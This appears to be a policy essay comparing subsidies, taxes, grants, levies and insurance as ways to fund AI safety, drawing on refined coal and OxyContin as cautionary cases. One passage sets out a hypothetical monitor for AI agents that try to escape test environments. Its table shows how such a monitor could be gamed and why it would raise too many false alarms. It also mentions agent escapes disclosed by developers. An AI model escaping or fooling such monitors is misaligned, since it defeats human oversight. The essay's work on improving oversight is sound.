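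Companies usually proved these reductions in a laboratory. Prest and Krupnick (2019), in *How Clean is "Refined Coal"?*, checked the results at working power stations, using monthly records from 639 boilers that burned more than 90 percent of the coal in the US power sector. At boilers with controls for the pollutant in question, refined coal reduced nitrogen oxides by 12.5 percent, sulphur dioxide by 2.3 percent and mercury by 24.1 percent. None of the several dozen boilers they could estimate separately met the legal requirement.

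One major laboratory tested the coal in a boiler of less than 1 megawatt, while the power stations' boilers averaged about 500 megawatts. According to GAO's *Refined Coal Production Tax Credit* (2021), a report from Congress's audit office, the companies chose the test conditions, and the test facility did not independently check that they matched those at the power stations. When companies asked the IRS to confirm that their tests qualified, its reviewers often had no engineer to help them and largely had to accept what the companies told them.

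The companies claimed about $8.9 billion between 2010 and 2020. S&P Global reports that the finance chief of Arthur J. Gallagher, an insurance broker that invested in the business, told investors about "staggering" returns of up to 500 percent.

Prest and Krupnick estimate that the health benefits in 2017 were about $457 million, against social costs of about $900 million. These costs include both treating the coal and the economic damage done by the taxes that fund the credit. Better enforcement might not have made the policy worthwhile. If every plant had met the nitrogen and sulphur targets, the benefits would have exceeded $3.6 billion. But most companies aimed for the easier mercury target, and meeting the nitrogen and mercury targets would have produced only about $213 million in measurable benefits.

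The credit also made it cheaper to keep burning coal. Companies that refined coal typically passed 75 cents to $2 a ton on to the power stations that burned it. Prest and Krupnick later modelled the effects by 2030 of extending the credit for another ten years. In their model, the extension kept open some refined coal plants that would otherwise have closed, according to Resources for the Future's *Refined Coal Is Still No Bargain*. At plants burning refined coal, the harm from more carbon dioxide outweighed the benefit from less nitrogen oxide and sulphur dioxide. Other coal and gas plants ran less or closed, so the overall environmental effect was slightly positive, but it was worth far less than the credit cost. The extension never happened, but the forecast closely matches Baumol and Oates's argument.

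Congress let the tax credit for refined coal expire at the end of 2021, and production dropped to nearly zero in the following quarter, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. refined coal production and consumption declines* (2022). This suggests that nearly all the production depended on the credit. A credit that pays almost entirely for work that would not otherwise happen can still be a poor use of money if that work does little good.

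The coal credit paid for each ton, so a power station got more benefit by burning more, but a credit for AI safety research would not automatically rise with sales of AI. Arbel's other proposal, a credit of perhaps 10 percent for businesses that subscribe to certified AI services, is much closer to the coal credit because it would rise with use and make the product cheaper. The public might still benefit if the certificate required a real improvement, but if companies could earn it in unrepresentative tests, the government would mostly be paying people to use more AI.

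### A safer version of OxyContin

In drug policy, Purdue Pharma profited from reducing a harm it had helped to create. It introduced OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, in 1996. Each pill released its dose over 12 hours, but people could crush it and take the whole dose at once. In 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading people about the risk of addiction and agreed to pay $600 million. OxyContin still earned more than $3 billion in 2010.

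That August, Purdue replaced the original pill with one that was difficult to crush or dissolve. In April 2013 the FDA (2013) allowed the company to describe the new pill's abuse-deterrent properties on its label. The agency also announced that it would not accept generic copies of the original because Purdue had withdrawn it for safety reasons. The original patent expired the same day, according to Slajda's *FDA's OxyContin Ruling May Spur New Battles Over Generics* (2013). Industry experts told Slajda that this kind of ruling amounted to a major patent extension. Most generic competition would seemingly have to wait until Purdue's exclusivity and patent on the new version ran out, according to RAPS's *Purdue's NDA for OxyContin Formally Withdrawn*.

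The FDA had a good reason to block cheap copies of the crushable pill, since they would have defeated the purpose of the new one. But blocking them also protected Purdue, which had sold the crushable pill for 14 years. Unlike an orphan drug developer, which earns exclusivity for treating a disease it didn't cause, Purdue kept most generic competitors away by making its own product less dangerous.

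The new pill reduced misuse of OxyContin by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. But heroin deaths more than tripled over the same period, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. To test whether the reformulation was responsible, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Heroin deaths followed nearly identical paths in both groups before 2010, then rose faster where misuse had been common. The researchers estimate that the reformulation may explain as much as 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

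Evans, Lieber and Power reached a similar conclusion from monthly data in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2018). Heroin deaths began to climb in September 2010, the month after the reformulation, and rose most in states where people already had more access to both heroin and prescription opioids. They estimate that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented. OxyContin's price did not jump when the pill changed, so price is unlikely to explain the switch to heroin.

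Some researchers doubt that the reformulation was a main cause, since heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues acknowledge that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007, but point out that this can't explain the sharp rise in 2010. Two studies that used different methods agree, which is fairly strong evidence that many people switched.

A subsidy for AI safeguards could run into the same problem. If one developer's model stops helping criminals write malicious software, some of them may switch to another company's model. Tests of the first model would show a real improvement, just as surveys showed less misuse of OxyContin, but the number of attacks might hardly change. Taxing only the first developer wouldn't stop criminals from switching either, so this part of the OxyContin case is a warning about any policy that makes only one product safer. Purdue's protection from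 competitors, by contrast, is relevant to the choice between taxing a company for harm and rewarding it for reducing the harm.

### When a tax is unavailable or ineffective

Supporters of a subsidy can accept the economic argument and reply that a Congress with little interest in new rules is unlikely to pass the tax. If no tax is available, the subsidy should be compared with no policy. In the earlier example, the release costs society 30 with no policy and 10 with the subsidy.

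Including the cost of raising the money makes the improvement smaller. Taxes discourage some useful work and investment, and Prest and Krupnick put this damage at 30 percent of the revenue. A subsidy of 40 would therefore cost society another 12, bringing the total loss to 22. That is still less than the loss of 30 without the subsidy, but if the safeguard were somewhat less effective, the subsidy would be worse than doing nothing.

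A tax can also do damage if the government sets it too high. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Han and colleagues, in which both taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development reduced risk under some conditions, but only the taxes could lead to too little innovation. In Tsoy's model, strict safety rules might cause a supplier to leave the market. Its exit would be a real loss if its worst errors were bad legal advice to travellers, but the right outcome if its release would do more harm than good.

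A tax on harm also leaves the spillover problem unsolved, so there would still be a case for public grants to fund research that other developers could use.

### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Instead of taxing harm in advance, a government can make companies compensate victims afterwards. This fails when the harm is more than the company can pay for, which Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". A company with $50 million can lose no more than $50 million, even if it causes $1 billion of damage. If the chance of an accident is 1 percent, the company's expected payment is $500,000, while the expected harm is $10 million. The company would therefore refuse to spend $2 million on a precaution that eliminated the risk, even though it would be worth the money to society.

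Frontier developers are rich, but the damages from a catastrophe could easily exceed their resources. If a court valued each life at $10 million, an attack that killed one million people would lead to claims of $10 trillion. That is more than six times Anthropic's valuation at its stock market listing, and the company's value would presumably collapse after such an event. A larger disaster might leave no working court to order a payment.

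In the earlier example, if the developer could pay only 60 in damages, it would earn 40 by releasing the model without safeguards and 20 by releasing it with them, so it would leave them out. Society would lose 30, compared with 10 under the subsidy, not counting the cost of raising the money for it. For very large harms, a subsidy may do better than liability alone because it pays for precautions in advance.

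However, Shavell also found that companies that can't pay for all the harm they cause have too much incentive to engage in dangerous activities. A subsidy can correct their lack of care, but it makes the activity even more profitable. A tax that a developer pays before release avoids both problems if the government can estimate the expected harm, which is extremely difficult for events that have never happened.

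### Untaxed rivals abroad

A US tax might also move AI development to countries without one. Jensen and colleagues note that governments may regulate too little because they want their own companies to win. If the tax in the earlier example stopped the American release, and a foreign company then made the same release without safeguards, the world would lose 30. With the subsidy, the American company would release a safer model and the world would lose 10.

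If the foreign company would step in only when the American one stayed out, the tax still leads to a smaller expected loss as long as the chance of such a replacement is below one in three. Including the 12 it costs to raise the money for the subsidy increases this threshold to about 73 percent.

Gan's racing model gives some reason to think that rivals would not fully replace a developer that slowed down. When one of the model's three developers cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is only 27 percent of what a rule binding all three would achieve, and real rivals abroad could respond quite differently. But the frontier developers that signed the White House accord are all American, so a US tax would reach far more of the industry than one developer's restraint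 does in Gan's model.

Foreign competition can also weaken the case for a subsidy. A US payment that makes computing cheaper for American companies gives a discount to a foreign developer's competitors. If the discount is too small to decide the race, Jensen and colleagues' model suggests that the foreign developer may respond by cutting its own spending on safety.

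## Subsidy designs that avoid these failures

Many problems with a safety credit arise because frontier developers would choose the research, carry it out and report what it cost. A funder can avoid some of them by giving the money to outsiders or by paying only for a finished product. A government could also tax developers to pay for outside research, or make them buy insurance.

### Grants to independent researchers

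A grant-maker can decide whether proposed work is worth the price without needing a regulator to approve anything, and it can turn down a project that a company would do anyway. The UK government's Alignment Project works this way. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Sixty projects shared £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each. In one of them, two Stanford scientists are trying to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict, which is the kind of exploratory work a 25 percent credit tends to miss.

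The UK AI Security Institute's smaller Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profit organisations. According to the institute's *Grants*, the fund asks for research that would not otherwise occur, and normally pays monthly in arrears once researchers have reported on agreed milestones. Asking for such research tests additionality directly, although officials must rely partly on what applicants tell them. Each grant has its own budget, so the costs are easy to separate.

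A grant-maker can deal with the measurement problem by judging applicants' arguments instead of relying on a score. In its 2026 call for proposals, which offered grants of up to $5 million or more, Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, warned that it tends to reject new benchmarks unless applicants give good reasons to think they measure the right thing and will keep doing so once developers try to score well on them. Applicants also had to explain what the foundation would learn if the project failed. Experts can still misjudge such arguments, but a tax inspector would have no opportunity to ask for them.

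Private donors now supply much more of this money than the British fund does. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a US organisation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. One $160 million grant, to the new alignment research organisation Resolution, is several times the Alignment Project's whole first round.

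Other private funders are growing too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts about $350 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. These figures are best guesses, and some money may appear twice when one funder gives through another.

Coefficient Giving says its main limit is staff time, so it has simplified its checks. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions help good projects start sooner but leave fewer chances to catch a bad one. The organisation also encourages grantees to offer higher salaries, so part of the extra money may go to bidding for the same researchers.

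Public grants are less dependable. In February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that the Alignment Project would open a second round. But the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed. The institute considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

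Fox (2025) proposed in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that governments set up a much larger Global Alignment Fund. Fox calculated that if 11 countries with AI safety institutes, or plans for them, each contributed 1 percent of their public research spending, the world's alignment budget would grow almost tenfold from a generous estimate of $400 million a year. That estimate is now out of date, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than twice as much to a somewhat broader field. Fox also argued that if a large research effort failed to solve alignment, governments would at least learn how hard the problem is.

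### Independence and access

Outside researchers often depend on AI companies for money. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support the project. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up the AI Safety Fund, which has raised more than $10 million since 2023 from them and several philanthropic donors. The independent Meridian Institute ran the fund until the institute announced in 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, has managed the money directly since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund*.

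The fund still pays for work that could embarrass its backers. The Frontier Model Forum's December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million, including Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users. But the companies could decline to refill the fund if they disliked the results.

Philanthropic money may also come to depend on the AI industry. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public as planned (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Only part of that money would go to AI safety, and a fall in AI share prices could shrink it.

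Access to models is a harder problem, because a grant can't buy it unless the developer agrees. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. Schmidt Sciences and the Alignment Project offer computing power and credits for using commercial models. With these credits, researchers can query a model, but they usually can't examine its internal workings or retrain it. They can do both with a downloadable model, but Schmidt Sciences notes that safety techniques don't carry over reliably from one family of models to another.

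Some outside organizations do have better access. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory to which Coefficient Giving recently committed more than $70 million over two years, helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. The UK AI Security Institute has priority access to leading models. A government that pays for outside research could require developers to give grantees similar access, under security rules. Without it, the most independent researchers will often have to study less advanced models.

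### Buying an audit tool

Prizes and purchase commitments suit products that a tester can try out. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross 142 miles of desert. No car finished, which the judges could determine without a theory of intelligence. Five cars completed a similar course the following year.

A prize is enough if the funder wants someone to show that something can be done. If the funder wants developers to use it, a purchase commitment is better because it can pay for each use. The donor plan for an advance market commitment lacks a specification, so here is a hypothetical one. The product is monitoring software that reads records of what AI agents do and warns staff when an agent tries to leave its test environment. Donors set aside $50 million to pay half the price of the first $100 million of use by frontier developers.

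| Requirement | How a vendor could meet it without making anyone safer |
|---|---|
| Catch 95 percent of 1,000 staged escape attempts | Catch 950 clumsy attempts and miss the 50 clever ones |
| Give a false alarm in no more than one ordinary run in 1,000 | Pass because the ordinary runs are simple office tasks that look nothing like an escape |
| Send each warning within 60 seconds | Send it to an inbox that nobody reads |
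| Work with agents from three companies | Choose companies whose agents all run on the same underlying model |
| Earn the top-up whenever a developer pays to use the monitor | Sell it to a developer that runs it on old records, and refund part of the price through another contract |

The monitor might be of little use even if nobody cheated. Suppose a developer's agents carry out one million tasks a day and try to escape in ten of them. A monitor that barely met the specification would catch nine or ten of these attempts but also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one warning in 100 would be real, so the staff would probably stop taking the warnings seriously.

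If the limit were one false alarm in 100,000 runs, about half the warnings would be real. But testers would need 300,000 ordinary runs without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the monitor met the limit. The runs would also have to include legitimate work that resembles an escape, such as testing a company's own network for weaknesses.

The staged attempts are the hardest part to get right. Schmidt Sciences complains that many current tests are easy to "train to", and a vendor could tune its monitor to the habits of the people who wrote the attempts. To reduce this problem, the funder could have several teams write new attempts after the vendor has submitted its final version, and set a separate pass mark for the cleverest attempts. It could also hold back half the money for a year and release it only if the monitor passed a fresh test, which would serve some of the same purpose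 as a confirmatory drug trial. Records of real incidents would be better still, if developers agreed to share them.

The funders would write the specification, pay the vendor, and pay a tester to check the result. Nobody would have to decide which of the vendor's costs counted as safety research. The funders could still pay for a monitor that the vendor was about to sell anyway, much as donors pledged money for the pneumococcal vaccine when late-stage trials were already under way. A cheap monitor might also encourage developers to run more agents or release them sooner.

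This approach should also work for storing models securely, because professional hackers can test the security. It works poorly for research whose result nobody can yet describe.

### A tax credit with conditions

A government that still wanted to pay developers could attach conditions to the credit. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation already has some, such as requiring developers to publish their findings and spend more than they did the year before. A stricter version would pay only for the increase in spending, which would cost the government far less for each new dollar of research.

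Publication helps with spillovers, because other developers can use what the government has helped pay for. But it may lead a developer to use the credit for work that its rivals can't easily copy, and to keep its most valuable findings outside the scheme. A developer could also abuse the permitted redactions, but a certifier with access to the full version could check that it had removed only dangerous details.

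A certifier could also check whether the spending was for safety research. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation doesn't include one. Arbel wants an attestation body but leaves the details to the article co-written with Eyal-Cohen.

It would probably be better for a public agency to assign certifiers, and change them every few years, than for each developer to hire its own, as companies hire accountants. Direct hiring would be simpler, but a certifier that rejected too many claims might lose customers. Every developer would instead pay a fee into a common fund. If each developer claimed a $250 million credit and each certification cost $10 million, the fee would be 4 percent of the credit. The agency would also have to stop certifiers from selling tax advice to the companies they checked.

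A public agency can have its own conflicts of interest, especially if the White House wants to help particular companies. The government could reduce this risk by publishing the criteria for choosing certifiers. One possible template is a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, to improve the voluntary review of frontier models (FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*). The Defense Department would choose assessors from federally funded research centres, which outside organisations run for the government. NIST, the US standards agency, would publish criteria. The proposal doesn't concern tax credits, and the centres would need more staff who understand frontier AI.

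A credit could also depend on passing an audit instead of on spending money. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters in *Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact* (September 2025) whether the U.S. or UK would pass a law granting tax incentives to companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. Such a law would remove the need to separate safety costs from product costs, but it would also reward developers that could already pass.

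### Taking the credit back after a failure

Eyal and Arbel's draft would make a developer repay past tax benefits if its systems caused a significant safety failure. Suppose a developer has collected $250 million a year for four years and has a 2 percent chance each year of a failure that would require it to repay all $1 billion. Its expected loss is $20 million a year. Halving the chance of failure would save it $10 million a year, a useful incentive, but one that may be tiny compared with the harm a failure would do to everyone else.

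Repayment also gives the developer a strong financial reason to hide failures. Governments know about some agent escapes because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them, and companies might disclose less if each report could force them to repay the credit. A better rule would probably require the developer to repay a moderate share of the credit after a failure it reported promptly, and all of it plus a penalty after one it hid.

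The law would also have to distinguish careless work from honest work that didn't succeed. A drug company keeps the orphan drug credit when its drug fails, because otherwise it would avoid difficult projects. An AI developer should likewise be able to keep the credit when a new safety method fails. The case for repayment is much stronger if the developer tells the certifier it has fixed a fault and then releases a model that still has the fault.

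### A levy for outside research

A levy would charge developers and give the money to independent researchers. As Narotzki describes Eyal and Arbel's draft, it contains a version of this levy in which developers would pay surcharges for preventable dangers, such as releasing a system that foreseeably damages critical infrastructure, and the government would spend the money on independent safety research and better benchmarks. The published article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would rely on recaptured tax benefits instead.

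Money from penalties would arrive too late to fund research that could prevent the first serious failure. If developers avoided serious failures for four years, researchers would get nothing during that time. A single failure might then bring in $1 billion. The government could invest that money and spend 4 percent of it a year, giving researchers a steady $40 million annually, but the funding would still start only after the failure.

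A regular levy would avoid this delay. Anthropic was spending $5.56 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure in mid-2026. At that rate, a 1 percent levy on this spending would raise about $222 million a year from Anthropic alone.

However, much of that spending serves existing customers. If Congress wanted to tax only the training of new models, developers would have to separate training from everything else. Companies would then try to relabel research as customer service, the reverse of the earlier relabelling problem. A charge on the number of operations used in a training run might be harder to avoid.

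*Reducing profit motivations in AI development* suggests taxing AI profits instead and giving the money directly to non-profit safety researchers. The proposal is partly meant to slow the spread of AI and discourage investors from chasing profit, though according to the paper, later advances might then spread more suddenly. OpenAI would pay no profit tax while it was making losses, even if it was training some of the world's most dangerous models.

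A levy makes frontier development slightly less profitable, whereas a credit does the opposite. The research funded by a 1 percent levy would probably matter more than any slowdown it caused. A flat levy also doesn't reward careful developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a related criticism of the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which collects a fixed tax on each barrel to ensure compensation for victims. Such funds are likely to produce the worst carelessness, because they cover losses regardless of who took precautions. A research fund wouldn't have the same effect, since it wouldn't pay for a developer's accidents.

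Legislators would also have to protect the money from other uses. The Asset's *Taxing AI to serve public good* compares an earmarked AI tax to the US gasoline tax that funds highways. But it lists safety research as one possible use of the money, alongside electricity grids, education technology and worker training.

### Required insurance

Requiring developers to carry insurance could get them to pay for safety work that a subsidy is meant to buy, though the requirement isn't itself a subsidy. An insurer that would owe $2 billion after a disaster has a reason to prevent it. It can inspect the developer, charge more for dangerous practices, fund research, or refuse cover.

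Insurance can also overcome the spillover problem. In the earlier example, none of five developers would pay for a $10 million safety method alone. If one insurer covers all five, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $2 billion claim, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the method cuts each chance to 0.8 percent, the insurer's expected claims fall by $20 million a year, so it would pay for the method.

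This depends heavily on the law. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends a mandate that applies only to the few companies at the frontier and covers only named catastrophic risks. Each company would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the policy couldn't exclude events such as biological weapons attacks or critical infrastructure failures. Companies couldn't use a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have little reason to challenge the parent's decisions. The insurer would need a financial strength rating of about A or better.

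The market probably wouldn't supply such policies on its own. Insurers told the paper's author, Cristian Trout, that a few of them might cover several hundred million dollars of risk for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year, which the largest could afford.

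Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers, as nuclear power operators have. If developers refused to form one, the government could threaten to make insurance companies cover them jointly at a higher price. Each developer in a mutual would have a reason to watch the others, since it would help pay for their accidents. Mutuals have a good record of preventing losses in other industries. But five developers that owned their insurer might all prefer loose standards when strict ones would slow them down.

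Liability law also matters. If a developer is liable only when it falls below industry standards, a single insurer can reduce claims by keeping those standards low. Some cyber insurers have also helped clients hire lawyers who keep damaging information confidential. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless.

Evidence on insurance from other industries is mixed but fairly encouraging for disasters. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution may sometimes make companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to reduce harm. Insurers have also priced some rare risks reasonably well, including nuclear accidents. They did badly with risks they had not thought of, such as business losses from long pandemic lockdowns.

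AI insurers would have little data, and most of the experts work for developers. Insurers could still refuse to cover a developer that lacked basic protections, or base its premiums on the size of its operations. Even crude premiums like these would make rapid expansion more expensive. But an insurer pays nothing above the policy limit, so it would have no financial reason to prefer a $2 billion disaster to a $10 trillion one. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

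### How the designs compare

The ratings in this table are judgements, and no government has tried any of the last four designs on frontier AI. "Good" means that a design largely solves the problem, "fair" that it helps, and "poor" that it leaves most of the problem in place. The first row is a plain 25 percent credit on all safety spending, for comparison.

| Design | Payment trigger | Measurable result | Separable cost | Additionality | Effect on the source of risk |
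|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain credit | Good: end of the tax year | Poor: pays for spending | Poor: developers label their own costs | Poor: covers work already planned | Poor: slightly raises developers' profits |
| Grants to outsiders | Good: funder's decision | Fair: expert judgement | Good: separate budgets | Good for exploratory work | Fair: developers get findings but no cash |
| Purchase commitment | Good: passed test and actual use | Fair: one narrow property | Good: no need to check costs | Fair: may reward a product already on its way | Fair: cheap tools may speed up releases |
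| Conditional credit | Fair: needs a certifier | Fair: certifier reviews the work | Fair: better checks, same shared costs | Fair: pays only for increases | Fair: repayment adds a small penalty |
| Levy for outside research | Good: same as grants | Fair: same as grants | Fair: clear grants, disputed tax base | Good for exploratory work | Good: makes frontier development dearer |
| Required insurance | Fair: needs a mandate and clear liability | Fair: estimated risk, few claims | Good: no need to label costs | Fair: insurer funds what should cut claims | Good up to the policy limit |
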